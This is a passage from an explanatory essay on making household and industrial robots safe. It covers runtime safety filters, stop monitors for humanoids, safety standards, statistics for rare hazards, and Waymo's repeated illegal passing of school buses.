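Human behaviour is harder to replace. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian trained on the 411 encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars in the Argoverse 2 dataset. The researchers used it to generate 29,934 sequences, about 73 for every real encounter, in which a collision was always less than five seconds away. That is enough for the safety analysis they had in mind, but the simulated pedestrian's behaviour is based entirely on how people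 behaved in those 411 encounters. If nobody in them turned back for a dropped toy, the model has little basis for predicting when someone will.

In a kitchen, this kind of mistake could teach the robot the wrong response. If the simulated toddler always pulls her hand away as the arm approaches, the policy can learn to keep the arm moving, but a real toddler may grab the mug instead.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by recording a real robot and using a stand-in for the person. One operator could steer the arm, with cold water in the mug, while another moves a doll into its path, much as the β-Data adversary moves groceries. The recording would then include real contact and sloshing. Researchers would still have to show that a policy trained with dolls reacts to children. They could begin by testing whether it recognises children in video filmed with no robot in the room.

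## The case for limits that act while the robot runs

A robot arm trained with dolls may learn to back away from a child, but a child will eventually do something that no operator did with a doll. Sinha and colleagues conclude that no training pipeline will cover every situation a general-purpose robot may meet. Engineers who accept this add a safety filter so that safety doesn't depend on the policy alone. The filter is a separate program that checks each intended movement just before the motors make it and changes or blocks any that would break a limit.

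If the arm must stay 20 centimetres away from people, an engineer can write that as a rule instead of recording thousands of carries and hoping that the policy learns the distance from them. The rule also applies in kitchens that are missing from the training data.

### How a safety filter works

Many times a second, a filter predicts what the policy's intended movement would do, such as how close it would bring the gripper to somebody's hand, and compares the result with the limit. If the movement is within the limit, the motors carry it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted movement.

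Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. It is positive on the safe side and zero at the limit. A movement a is permitted if

ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where x is the current state, ḣ(x, a) is how fast the margin h would change if the robot made movement a, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The less margin remains, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

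For the 20-centimetre rule, h is d − 0.2, where d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the person. If the engineer chooses α(h) = 2h, the gripper may approach a stationary person at up to 2(d − 0.2) metres per second.

| Distance to the person | Margin | Fastest permitted approach |
|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 50 cm | 1.0 m/s |
| 45 cm | 25 cm | 0.5 m/s |
| 30 cm | 10 cm | 0.2 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0 | 0 |

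If the policy moves the arm straight towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the gripper is 45 centimetres away, then slows it progressively. Suppose that at 30 centimetres the policy commands 0.4 metres per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways. The filter chooses the nearest permitted movement, which reduces the speed towards the person to 0.2 and keeps the sideways speed at 0.3.

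The rule guarantees the distance only if the filter has accurate information and the motors carry out its commands. If the person's hand is moving towards the gripper at 0.3 metres per second and is 30 centimetres away, the arm has to retreat at 0.1 metres per second. A filter that treated the hand as stationary would let the arm keep approaching, and the margin would run out in about a quarter of a second. Delays in sensing and braking require extra distance, which industrial engineers calculate with a separate formula.

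Filters can also enforce other limits. The filter in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* checks eight things: collisions with surroundings, self-collision, joint positions, speed and acceleration, balance, slopes and steps, forbidden areas, and stopping distance. The stopping-distance check requires every movement to end in a state from which the robot can still brake safely. Without it, a robot could pass the other checks on every movement and still reach a position where a collision was unavoidable.

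### When a filter pushes the robot off its data

A filter's corrections can cause a new problem by moving the arm to places that no demonstration showed. Huang, Chang and colleagues measured how much this matters, and whether different demonstrations help, in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026). They used one real robot arm and two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. In every test an object blocked the direct path. A detector and a depth camera located the object, software fitted one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper, and the filter kept the two ellipsoids from overlapping.

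The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task plus 150 more of one of three kinds. The first kind was also ordinary, with objects on the table but none in the way. In the second, the operator took curved paths or passed to the left or right, although nothing blocked the direct path. In the third, an object blocked the direct path, and the operator went over or around it. Each figure below is the share of 20 runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

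| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Going around an object | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations hit the object in every run without the filter and in none with it, but the filter often stopped them from finishing the task. π0.5, for example, closed the drawer in 45 per cent of runs without the filter and only 5 per cent with it. Training on varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance, even when the operators had never had to avoid anything.

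The gain came more from the variety of the demonstrations than from their number. After training on varied paths with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still completed the sponge task safely in 50 per cent of runs. The skill also carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations of moving the sponge around an object and 100 ordinary demonstrations of closing the drawer closed the drawer safely in 65 per cent of runs.

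Huang and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason. Let D be the distance between the situations in a dataset and those a filtered robot meets, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). If varied demonstrations make up a share β of the data, then

D(mixture) ≤ (1 − β) × D(ordinary) + β × D(varied).

In the experiment, β was 150/200, or 0.75. If D were 1.6 for ordinary demonstrations and 0.8 for varied ones, D for the mixture would be at most 1.0. Nobody can calculate these distances in advance, because the situations a filtered robot meets depend on the policy, the filter and the room. A smaller distance also doesn't guarantee that the policy will act well.

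Good data did not make the filter unnecessary either. When the group switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80 per cent of runs after training on varied paths and 65 per cent after training on going around objects. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

The table shows no collisions in 240 filtered runs, but that is a small test. By the rule of three, the collision rate is probably below about 1.3 per cent, if the runs were independent. A household arm that passes somebody 100 times a day would need much stronger evidence. The obstacles were also objects placed on a tabletop, which are easier to avoid than a child's moving hand.

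Another way to keep the robot in familiar situations is to let the filter slow the arm but not change its path. This works when the obstacle is a person who will soon step aside, but if a toaster blocks the path, the arm stays stopped in front of it.

### Predicting risk before moving

A filter removes forbidden movements but doesn't show which permitted one is best. *Calibrated Predictive Safety* adds a world model to compare movements. A policy and other planning programs propose 16 short movements, and the world model predicts how likely each is to cause a collision, get the robot stuck or advance the task. The robot makes the best-scoring movement that passes the filter. If none passes, it brakes.

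The researchers tested the risk predictions on data from LIBERO, ran the whole system in the LIBERO-Long simulator and measured its speed on real computer hardware. They did not test it on a real robot, and they did not run a planned test of whether re-ranking recorded movements picks better ones. Each row below comes from 600 simulated episodes.

| System | Task completed | Collision | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
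| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With the filter | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With risk prediction | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

Most of the improvement in safety came from the filter, which cut collisions from 18 to 4 per cent. Adding risk prediction to the filter mainly helped the robot finish more tasks and get stuck less often. The 7-point gain in success over the filter alone is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.014), but the 3-point gain over risk prediction alone could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.29). Some collisions still happened with the filter on, and its guarantee covers only hazards included in its model of the robot and surroundings.

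The researchers deliberately kept predicted risk separate from the filter's limits. If they had instead subtracted a large penalty from the score of any movement that looked dangerous, a wrong prediction of almost no risk would have produced almost no penalty, and the robot could then have chosen the dangerous movement. This is a realistic worry because the learned predictor missed 14 per cent of collisions in its own test.

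### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A robot could also be more careful whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar. A program can detect this by scoring how much each camera image differs from the training images and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction is a simple way to choose the threshold. An engineer records 99 ordinary carries, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 numbers. A new ordinary carry then has at most a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm, provided conditions haven't changed.

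That calculation limits false alarms but not the number of dangerous situations the detector will miss. Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate may be too high. Suppose one carry in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. In 10,000 carries it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. A parent who has to approve 500 harmless carries will probably stop looking closely. Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests for help can overwhelm people and slow the robot down.

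They also question what "unfamiliar" means for a policy built on a model trained on much of the internet. Even with a clear definition, being unfamiliar is different from being dangerous. New wallpaper could trigger an alarm, while a toddler reaching for hot tea might not if the training data contain many children at kitchen tables.

After an alarm, the robot needs a safe response, such as slowing down, asking a person what they meant or withdrawing. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety*, a robot with no permitted movement first brakes, then tries to reverse to the last position where it had one, then searches more widely for a new plan, and finally calls a human operator.

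NVIDIA describes a working warehouse system in which fixed cameras track people and forklifts. A monitor checks the camera images for blocked lenses, steam, dimmed lights and other conditions unlike the training data. When it finds one, the system stops relying on the cameras and switches the forklift's own safety functions back on. This is sensible because those functions don't depend on the doubtful images.

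### Robots that can't simply stop

Switching off a walking humanoid's motors can hurt people nearby because the robot falls over, whereas a language model can refuse a request without that risk. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that an early version of its humanoid, Digit, would fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power.

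Even a controlled stop can be dangerous. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens use a routine that makes a humanoid stand with its arms at its sides. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that this is risky if people surround the robot, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. A humanoid carrying a mug of tea might have to put it down before it stops.

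Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict from a robot's state whether it can stop safely. To produce the training data, they recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and released it. They then loaded moments from these runs into a simulator, triggered the stopping routine and checked whether the robot reached a stable stance without falling, hitting anything or exceeding its joint limits. The aim is to trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position from which it can't stop safely.

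| Test | Unsafe moments caught | Safe moments recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 99% | 62% |
| Simulation, middle setting | 94% | 94% |
| Simulation, least cautious setting | 82% | 99% |
| Five new runs of the real robot | 94% | 70% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor wrongly flagged 38 per cent of safe moments. A robot that stopped each time would get little done, and the unnecessary stops could themselves cause injuries.

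The monitor's training data also has gaps. When the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe moments the monitor caught fell from 89 to 75 per cent. Feet that would normally slide a little gripped the floor and tipped the robot forward, which the monitor hadn't been trained to recognise. A household robot might have the same problem on a new carpet.

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a reliability level in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. This is their inference from accuracy in simulation, not a certification. The real-robot figure, 94 per cent, is below the 99 per cent threshold.

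### A filter depends on what the robot perceives

The main objection to safety filters is that many of them rely on learned perception. In the experiment with the sponge and drawer, the filter got the obstacle's position from GroundingDINO, a neural network that finds objects in images from written descriptions. If such a detector misses a toddler's hand, the filter leaves the hand out when it calculates the margin and permits a movement straight into it. The gap in the data has moved from the policy to the detector, as it does with the child detector that a restricted operating domain requires, but it is probably easier to fill there.

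Two programs are still safer than one if they fail in different situations. Suppose the policy moves towards a hand in 1 per cent of encounters, and the detector misses the hand in 1 per cent. If these errors are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 encounters. If dim light causes both, they could happen together as often as once in 100. A developer who trains the policy and the detector on pictures of the same bright kitchens may get much less protection than the separate error rates suggest.

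Some limits need little or no learned perception. A cap on motor force works even if the robot fails to detect a person. Laser scanners and depth cameras measure whether something occupies a space without identifying it, though depth cameras can miss transparent objects. But a robot that avoids every object can't pick up a mug, so it also needs a way to distinguish the objects it may touch from those it may not.

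The objection is strongest for semantic hazards. A distance limit can keep the arm from hitting a toddler, but it won't stop the arm from handing her hot tea. To prevent that, a filter would have to recognise the drink, estimate the child's age and identify the combination as dangerous. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the protective programs for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. Such a program would itself need broad training data.

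Learned perception can also weaken existing protection. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift's onboard sensors register the walls of a trailer as obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The system temporarily switches off those onboard safety functions when the warehouse cameras detect no workers in the loading area. It makes this decision on an isolated processor and discards old camera reports, but a worker the cameras miss is less protected than before.

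### What standards require

Industrial safety standards don't rely on the main control program to protect people. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger and a protective stop that safety devices can trigger. ISO 13849 grades such functions by how often they fail dangerously. Digit's onboard safety controller provides functions at performance level d, according to Automation World. That level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

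These grades suit switches and simple controllers better than neural networks, which can miss a person even when nothing has broken. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI in safety functions, and a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to it, wants developers to measure how often their models fail, identify why, and keep checking performance after deployment.

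There is no finished international safety standard yet specific to robots that have to balance, but a committee is writing one for industrial use, ISO 25785-1. In Europe, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive in early 2027. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, and Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and far fewer covered standards.

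Until recently, Agility dealt with the remaining risk by keeping every deployed Digit behind physical barriers, which protect people however badly the robot perceives them. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, designed to work near people without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. The article adds that legged humanoids are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. Without the barrier, people's safety depends much more on how reliably Digit detects them.

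## Can rare events be covered by collecting more data?

A company that removes the barrier around a robot needs to know how often the robot will meet a danger missing from its training data. Supporters of collecting more data expect a large enough record of ordinary life to contain nearly every danger, but whether it would depends largely on how rare the rarest dangers are.

Suppose kitchens contain 1,000 kinds of hazard, such as a cable looped through a mug's handle or a cat jumping onto the robot's arm, and each kind occurs once per million hours on average. A developer who records 500,000 hours, about as much as Generalist used for GEN-1, would capture each kind 0.5 times on average. If events happen independently, the chance of missing a given kind is e^(−0.5), or 0.607, so the dataset would miss about 607 of the 1,000 kinds.

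Together, those 607 kinds will still occur 607 times per million hours, or about once every 1,650 hours. A robot that works four hours a day would encounter one about every 14 months, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would encounter about 24 a day.

The other kinds are barely covered. About 303 appear exactly once and 90 more than once. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 kinds appears five times or more is only 16 per cent.

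### Estimating what the data missed

A real developer doesn't know how many kinds of hazard exist, but can still estimate how often the missing ones will occur. The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953 and is named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

rate of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / hours recorded

Here that is 303 / 500,000, or once every 1,650 hours, which matches the true rate.

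To see why this works, suppose a kind of hazard occurs λ times an hour. The chance that it appears exactly once in T hours is λT × e^(−λT). Dividing by T gives λ × e^(−λT), which is the hazard's rate multiplied by the chance that it is missing from the dataset. Adding this up over all kinds of hazard gives the expected rate of unseen hazards, even if some kinds are far rarer than others.

The original version counts samples instead of hours, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Random variation is also small in a dataset this large. The recordings contain about 500 hazardous events, and 61 per cent of future events should be of unseen kinds. By a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the probability that the true share is at least ten percentage points above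 its expected value is at most e^(−0.1² × 500), or 0.7 per cent.

The estimate can also help a developer decide whether to keep recording. A second kitchen might be just as dangerous overall as the one above but have a longer tail of rare hazards, with 500 kinds that each occur once per million hours and 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 million hours.

| Hours recorded | Unseen hazard occurs every (1,000 equally rare kinds) | Unseen hazard occurs every (long tail) |
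|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1,650 hours | 1,250 hours |
| 2 million | 7,400 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 10 million | 22 million hours | 2,200 hours |

In the first kitchen, more data solves the problem. At the rate Figure reported for its video uploads, collecting 10 million hours would take about eight months. In the second kitchen, 20 times as much data cuts the rate of unseen hazards by less than half. A developer can tell which case applies by checking whether new recordings keep turning up kinds of hazard that appear only once in the data.

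### When the estimate fails

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that events are independent. Suppose a family's cat jumps onto the robot arm two days in a row. If every hazard repeated like this, no kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero even though 607 kinds would still be missing from the data. Counting the households in which each kind occurred, instead of the individual events, largely fixes this.

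The estimate also works only if somebody can recognise a hazard and decide which kind it is. Software that searches the recordings for a fixed list of hazards will never find a new kind. The result depends on how finely the developer divides hazards into kinds. If a phone cable and an apron string caught in a handle count as the same kind, fewer kinds appear only once and the estimate falls. If every event counts as its own kind, the estimate is that every future hazard will be new.

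*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much the choice of categories matters, using recordings from motion sensors that people wore. The paper starts with 14 activities, then splits them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gives 78 combinations. When the same recordings were divided still more finely, about 95 per cent of them fell into combinations with fewer than five examples. For safety, two events should count as the same kind if a policy that has learned to handle one can also handle the other, but nobody knows whether it can before testing it.

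The last assumption is that the robot will work in a world like the one in the recordings. The world changes as new gadgets go on sale and children grow. More importantly, the robot itself creates new hazards. GEN-1's pretraining recordings show people working without robots, so they can't include a toddler grabbing a robot's arm, however many hours Generalist collects. The Good-Turing estimate would miss all such hazards.

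Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate covers only how often unseen hazards occur, not how badly they hurt people. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each situation by its risk, but a developer can't assign a weight to a hazard nobody has thought of.

### What a clean record proves

The rule of three applies to hours of use as well as to separate trials, so developers can use it to bound the rate of a danger that has never occurred. If the danger arises λ times an hour on average, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the hourly rate is therefore about 3/n.

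If 500,000 hours of robot use include no scalds, scalds could still happen as often as once every 167,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 robots, which works 40,000 hours a day, would cause one scald about every four days.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by itself at the time. The paper used American figures for 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. All the distances below are for 95 per cent confidence.

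| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers (80 per cent chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

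The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take much longer, because about 96 deaths would have to occur first. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before putting them on sale.

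Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Those miles included crashes, so the calculation for a perfect record doesn't directly apply. But for more frequent kinds of harm, the evidence is now strong. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 220 million miles to the end of March than human drivers had in the same areas. An improvement that large takes far fewer miles to detect than one of 20 per cent.

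The company had to put its cars on public roads to collect most of this evidence. A maker of household robots would have to test its robots in people's homes to collect similar evidence.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from even once recorded. Liu and Feng (2024) call this the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. A training algorithm averages over many recordings to adjust the policy's parameters. If a child grabs the mug in one carry out of a million, the small, irrelevant adjustments from the other carries outweigh the useful adjustment from that one.

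Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the adjustment needed for safety. One averages over all the recordings, and the other ignores the contribution of ordinary ones. If rare events make up a share ρ of the data, then under their assumptions

variance using everything ≥ (variance using only rare events) / ρ.

If ρ is one in a million, the ordinary method has at least a million times the variance, so it needs at least a million times as much data for an equally precise adjustment. When an event becomes ten times rarer, the lower bound on the variance rises tenfold. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

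Dangerous events become harder to cover as cars get safer, because a safer car has fewer of them to learn from. Common methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio of ordinary to safety-critical cases often exceeds a million to one. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that a car needs to train on near misses it handled well, as well as on crashes, so that training can reward good responses and penalise bad ones.

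The theorem assumes that ordinary recordings contribute nothing, on average, to learning about the rare event. This assumption is a reasonable approximation in some driving tests, but supporters of scale dispute it. If a policy can learn much of what it needs when a child bumps a mug of tea from recordings of ordinary carrying, the curse is weaker than the formula implies.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

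Simulation can greatly reduce the testing needed to measure known dangers. Suppose a robot arm carries tea, and a child stands within reach on one trip in 1,000. The arm spills the tea on 1 per cent of those trips and never otherwise, which is one spill in 100,000 trips overall. An engineer would need to simulate about a million ordinary trips to see ten spills, but only about 1,000 trips if every simulation placed a child within reach.

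She could instead put a child in half the simulated carries. Then 2,000 carries would include 1,000 with a child and produce about ten spills. Because she has made children 500 times more common than in reality, she counts each spill as 1/500 of a spill. The estimated spill rate is 10 × (1/500) / 2,000, which is again one in 100,000, but she needs 500 times fewer carries to get it.

Importance sampling gives each simulated accident the weight P(x)/q(x), where P(x) is the probability of situation x in the real world and q(x) is its probability in the simulation. Choosing q is difficult when an accident depends on what many cars do over many seconds, because the weights can vary so much that the estimated accident rate becomes useless.

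In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while the other vehicles drove normally. To deal with the curse of rarity, they discarded the more than 99 per cent of moments that could not soon lead to a crash. A version trained on all the moments failed to learn.

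In a simulation of a car driving 400 metres on a two-lane highway, the dangerous moves raised the crash rate from about 1.6 in 10 million tests to 3.2 in 1,000. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating it to within 30 per cent took 91,000 tests on average instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. Trips of 25 kilometres needed about 940 times fewer tests. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

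These very large savings apply only to dangers that the simulator can produce. The weighted estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every situation that can cause an accident. If the simulated kitchen has no cat, the estimate will leave out the risk from cats, however many tests the engineer runs. For example, Feng and colleagues varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather. The method also needs the real frequencies, P(x). Recordings of traffic supply these for driving, but an engineer has much less data on how often toddlers reach for robot arms.

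Training data made in a simulator also leave out any hazard that nobody put into it.

### If the policy can generalise

Supporters of scale can reasonably reply that a policy need not have seen a hazard to handle it. Liu and Feng themselves list better generalisation as a possible way round the curse of rarity, and note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. A person who has never seen a cable looped through a mug's handle still knows to unhook it before lifting the mug.

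A dataset can leave out many kinds of hazard if the policy trained on it generalises well. Suppose the 1,000 kinds fall into 50 families of 20, and a policy that has learned one member of a family can handle the others. Each family then occurs once every 50,000 hours, so a dataset of 500,000 hours contains about ten examples of each. The chance that any family is missing is about 0.2 per cent, so the policy would probably be able to handle the 607 kinds that were never recorded.

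Pal and colleagues give a formula that shows what is at stake. If a share B of encounters involves hazards with too few examples, then

overall success = (1 − B) × success on well-covered hazards + B × success on the rest.

If B is 0.607 and one example is enough to cover a hazard, which is a generous assumption, a policy that handles 99 per cent of covered hazards and 50 per cent of the others succeeds in 69 per cent of hazardous encounters. If it handles 95 per cent of the others, it succeeds in 97 per cent. The improvement comes from dealing better with hazards the policy has never seen.

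It isn't clear from current evidence how well robots can handle rare events that are missing from their training data. Generalist's robot swept with a banana and scooped with a dustpan, which suggests that some physical skills carry over to unfamiliar objects. But the task, sweeping up a block, wasn't hazardous, and policies trained on varied data can still learn shortcuts that fail when conditions change. Power laws for average prediction error don't help much in predicting how a robot will handle rare events, because the average mostly reflects ordinary moments.

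A direct test would hold out some kinds of hazard. A team could list 40 hazards, choose 20 at random and remove every example of them from the training data. It would then train the same policy on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 hours of the remaining data and expose each version to all 40 hazards, using cold water, dolls and padded obstacles. It would measure harm directly, such as how much water lands on a doll or how hard the arm hits it. If harm from the held-out hazards fell about as fast as harm from the others, the case for collecting more data would be much stronger. If harm from the held-out hazards levelled off while task success kept rising, more data of the same sort would not be enough.

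The experiment would be large but feasible. Showing that a policy causes harm in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters with one hazard takes about 300 trials without harm, by the rule of three. Testing three policies on 20 held-out hazards would therefore take about 18,000 trials, not many more than the 15,000 that Lin and colleagues ran for their study of new environments.

Twenty kinds of hazard would still be a small sample of what can go wrong in a kitchen. If the policy handled all 20 safely, it could still fail on up to about 14 per cent of other kinds, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 held-out kinds, so the team would do better to test more kinds with fewer trials of each. Even then, the limit would apply only to hazards like those on the team's list. The list would probably be more realistic if parents, carers and accident investigators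 wrote it, rather than the engineers who trained the policy.

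## Does filling a known gap fix the behaviour? Robotaxis and school buses

When a robot keeps making the same dangerous mistake, its developer can record more of the situation, retrain the robot and see whether the mistake stops. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Every American state bans passing a bus while its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from its side) is out, because children may be crossing. All 519 of the Austin school district's buses have cameras to catch drivers who do this, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, so this failure has an unusually good public record.

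### From Atlanta to a second federal inquiry

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before.

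The Atlanta incident led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own footage. By 20 November it had found 19 illegal passes since August, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updated software was in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet.

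The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school travel times, and Waymo refused. In early December, the district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered buses and a car park for further work on the software. Waymo brought two cars for four hours, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo's later description of this as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions".

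On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the November software and so needed no further repair. But the district recorded more passes on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought its total to 24. By March it had issued 25 tickets. "The Waymos were not learning," the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026).

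On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

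### Did the cars get better?

Austin's figures suggest that they did. The district counted 19 passes in about the first 13 weeks of the school year, five in the next eight weeks (which included the Christmas holiday) and about one in the eight weeks after that. At the autumn rate, the last period would have had about a dozen. If Waymo is right that it has had no citations since March, the improvement has lasted, although a citation usually requires a camera on the bus, which many districts may not have.

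NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't contradict this. Schools were open for roughly 36 of the 50 weeks between the fix and the query, but for about 13 weeks between the faulty software release in August and the fix. Most incidents would therefore have come after the fix even if the weekly rate fell by 60 per cent. NHTSA must also have counted incidents differently from Austin, where most of the recorded passes came before the fix.

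Comparisons with human drivers have a similar problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its November update made its cars better than people around school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin and gets 12 per cent, against roughly 1 per cent for local drivers. But a robotaxi that works all day encounters many more buses than a commuter's car does. A fair comparison would require violations per stopped bus encountered, which Waymo has not published.

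Pickford's comparison is harder to dismiss. About 98 per cent of drivers ticketed in Austin during the first half of the school year did not get a second ticket. Waymo's cars share software, so the company could in principle have corrected them all after the first ticket.

### A faulty rule, a hidden sign or a wrong answer

Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars applied the wrong rule. They are designed not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. The recall update prioritises staying stopped over clearing the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

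On this account, the cars recognised the bus and then made a bad decision, so more pictures of buses would have helped little. Training data could still have contributed to the problem, because programs that predict other road users' movements usually learn from recorded traffic. The recall report doesn't explain what changed in the prediction method or whether the change involved new data.

The explanation also doesn't account for every incident. Koopman points out that in many of the videos, the cars never visibly stopped or even slowed. Several kept accelerating past the bus, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A fault that makes a stopped car set off too early can't easily explain these cases, nor can it explain passes by cars that already had the fix.

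Waymo gave a different reason for the Atlanta incident. The company told Reuters, as quoted in The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis under investigation for screwing up what should be the easiest thing to not screw up*, that the car had approached from an angle where neither the flashing lights nor the stop sign was visible. This is plausible for a car coming from the right, since the stop arm is on the left. It would also be a data gap if the training recordings showed stopped buses mostly from in front and behind. But the car then drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm, so a hidden sign explains at most the start of the manoeuvre.

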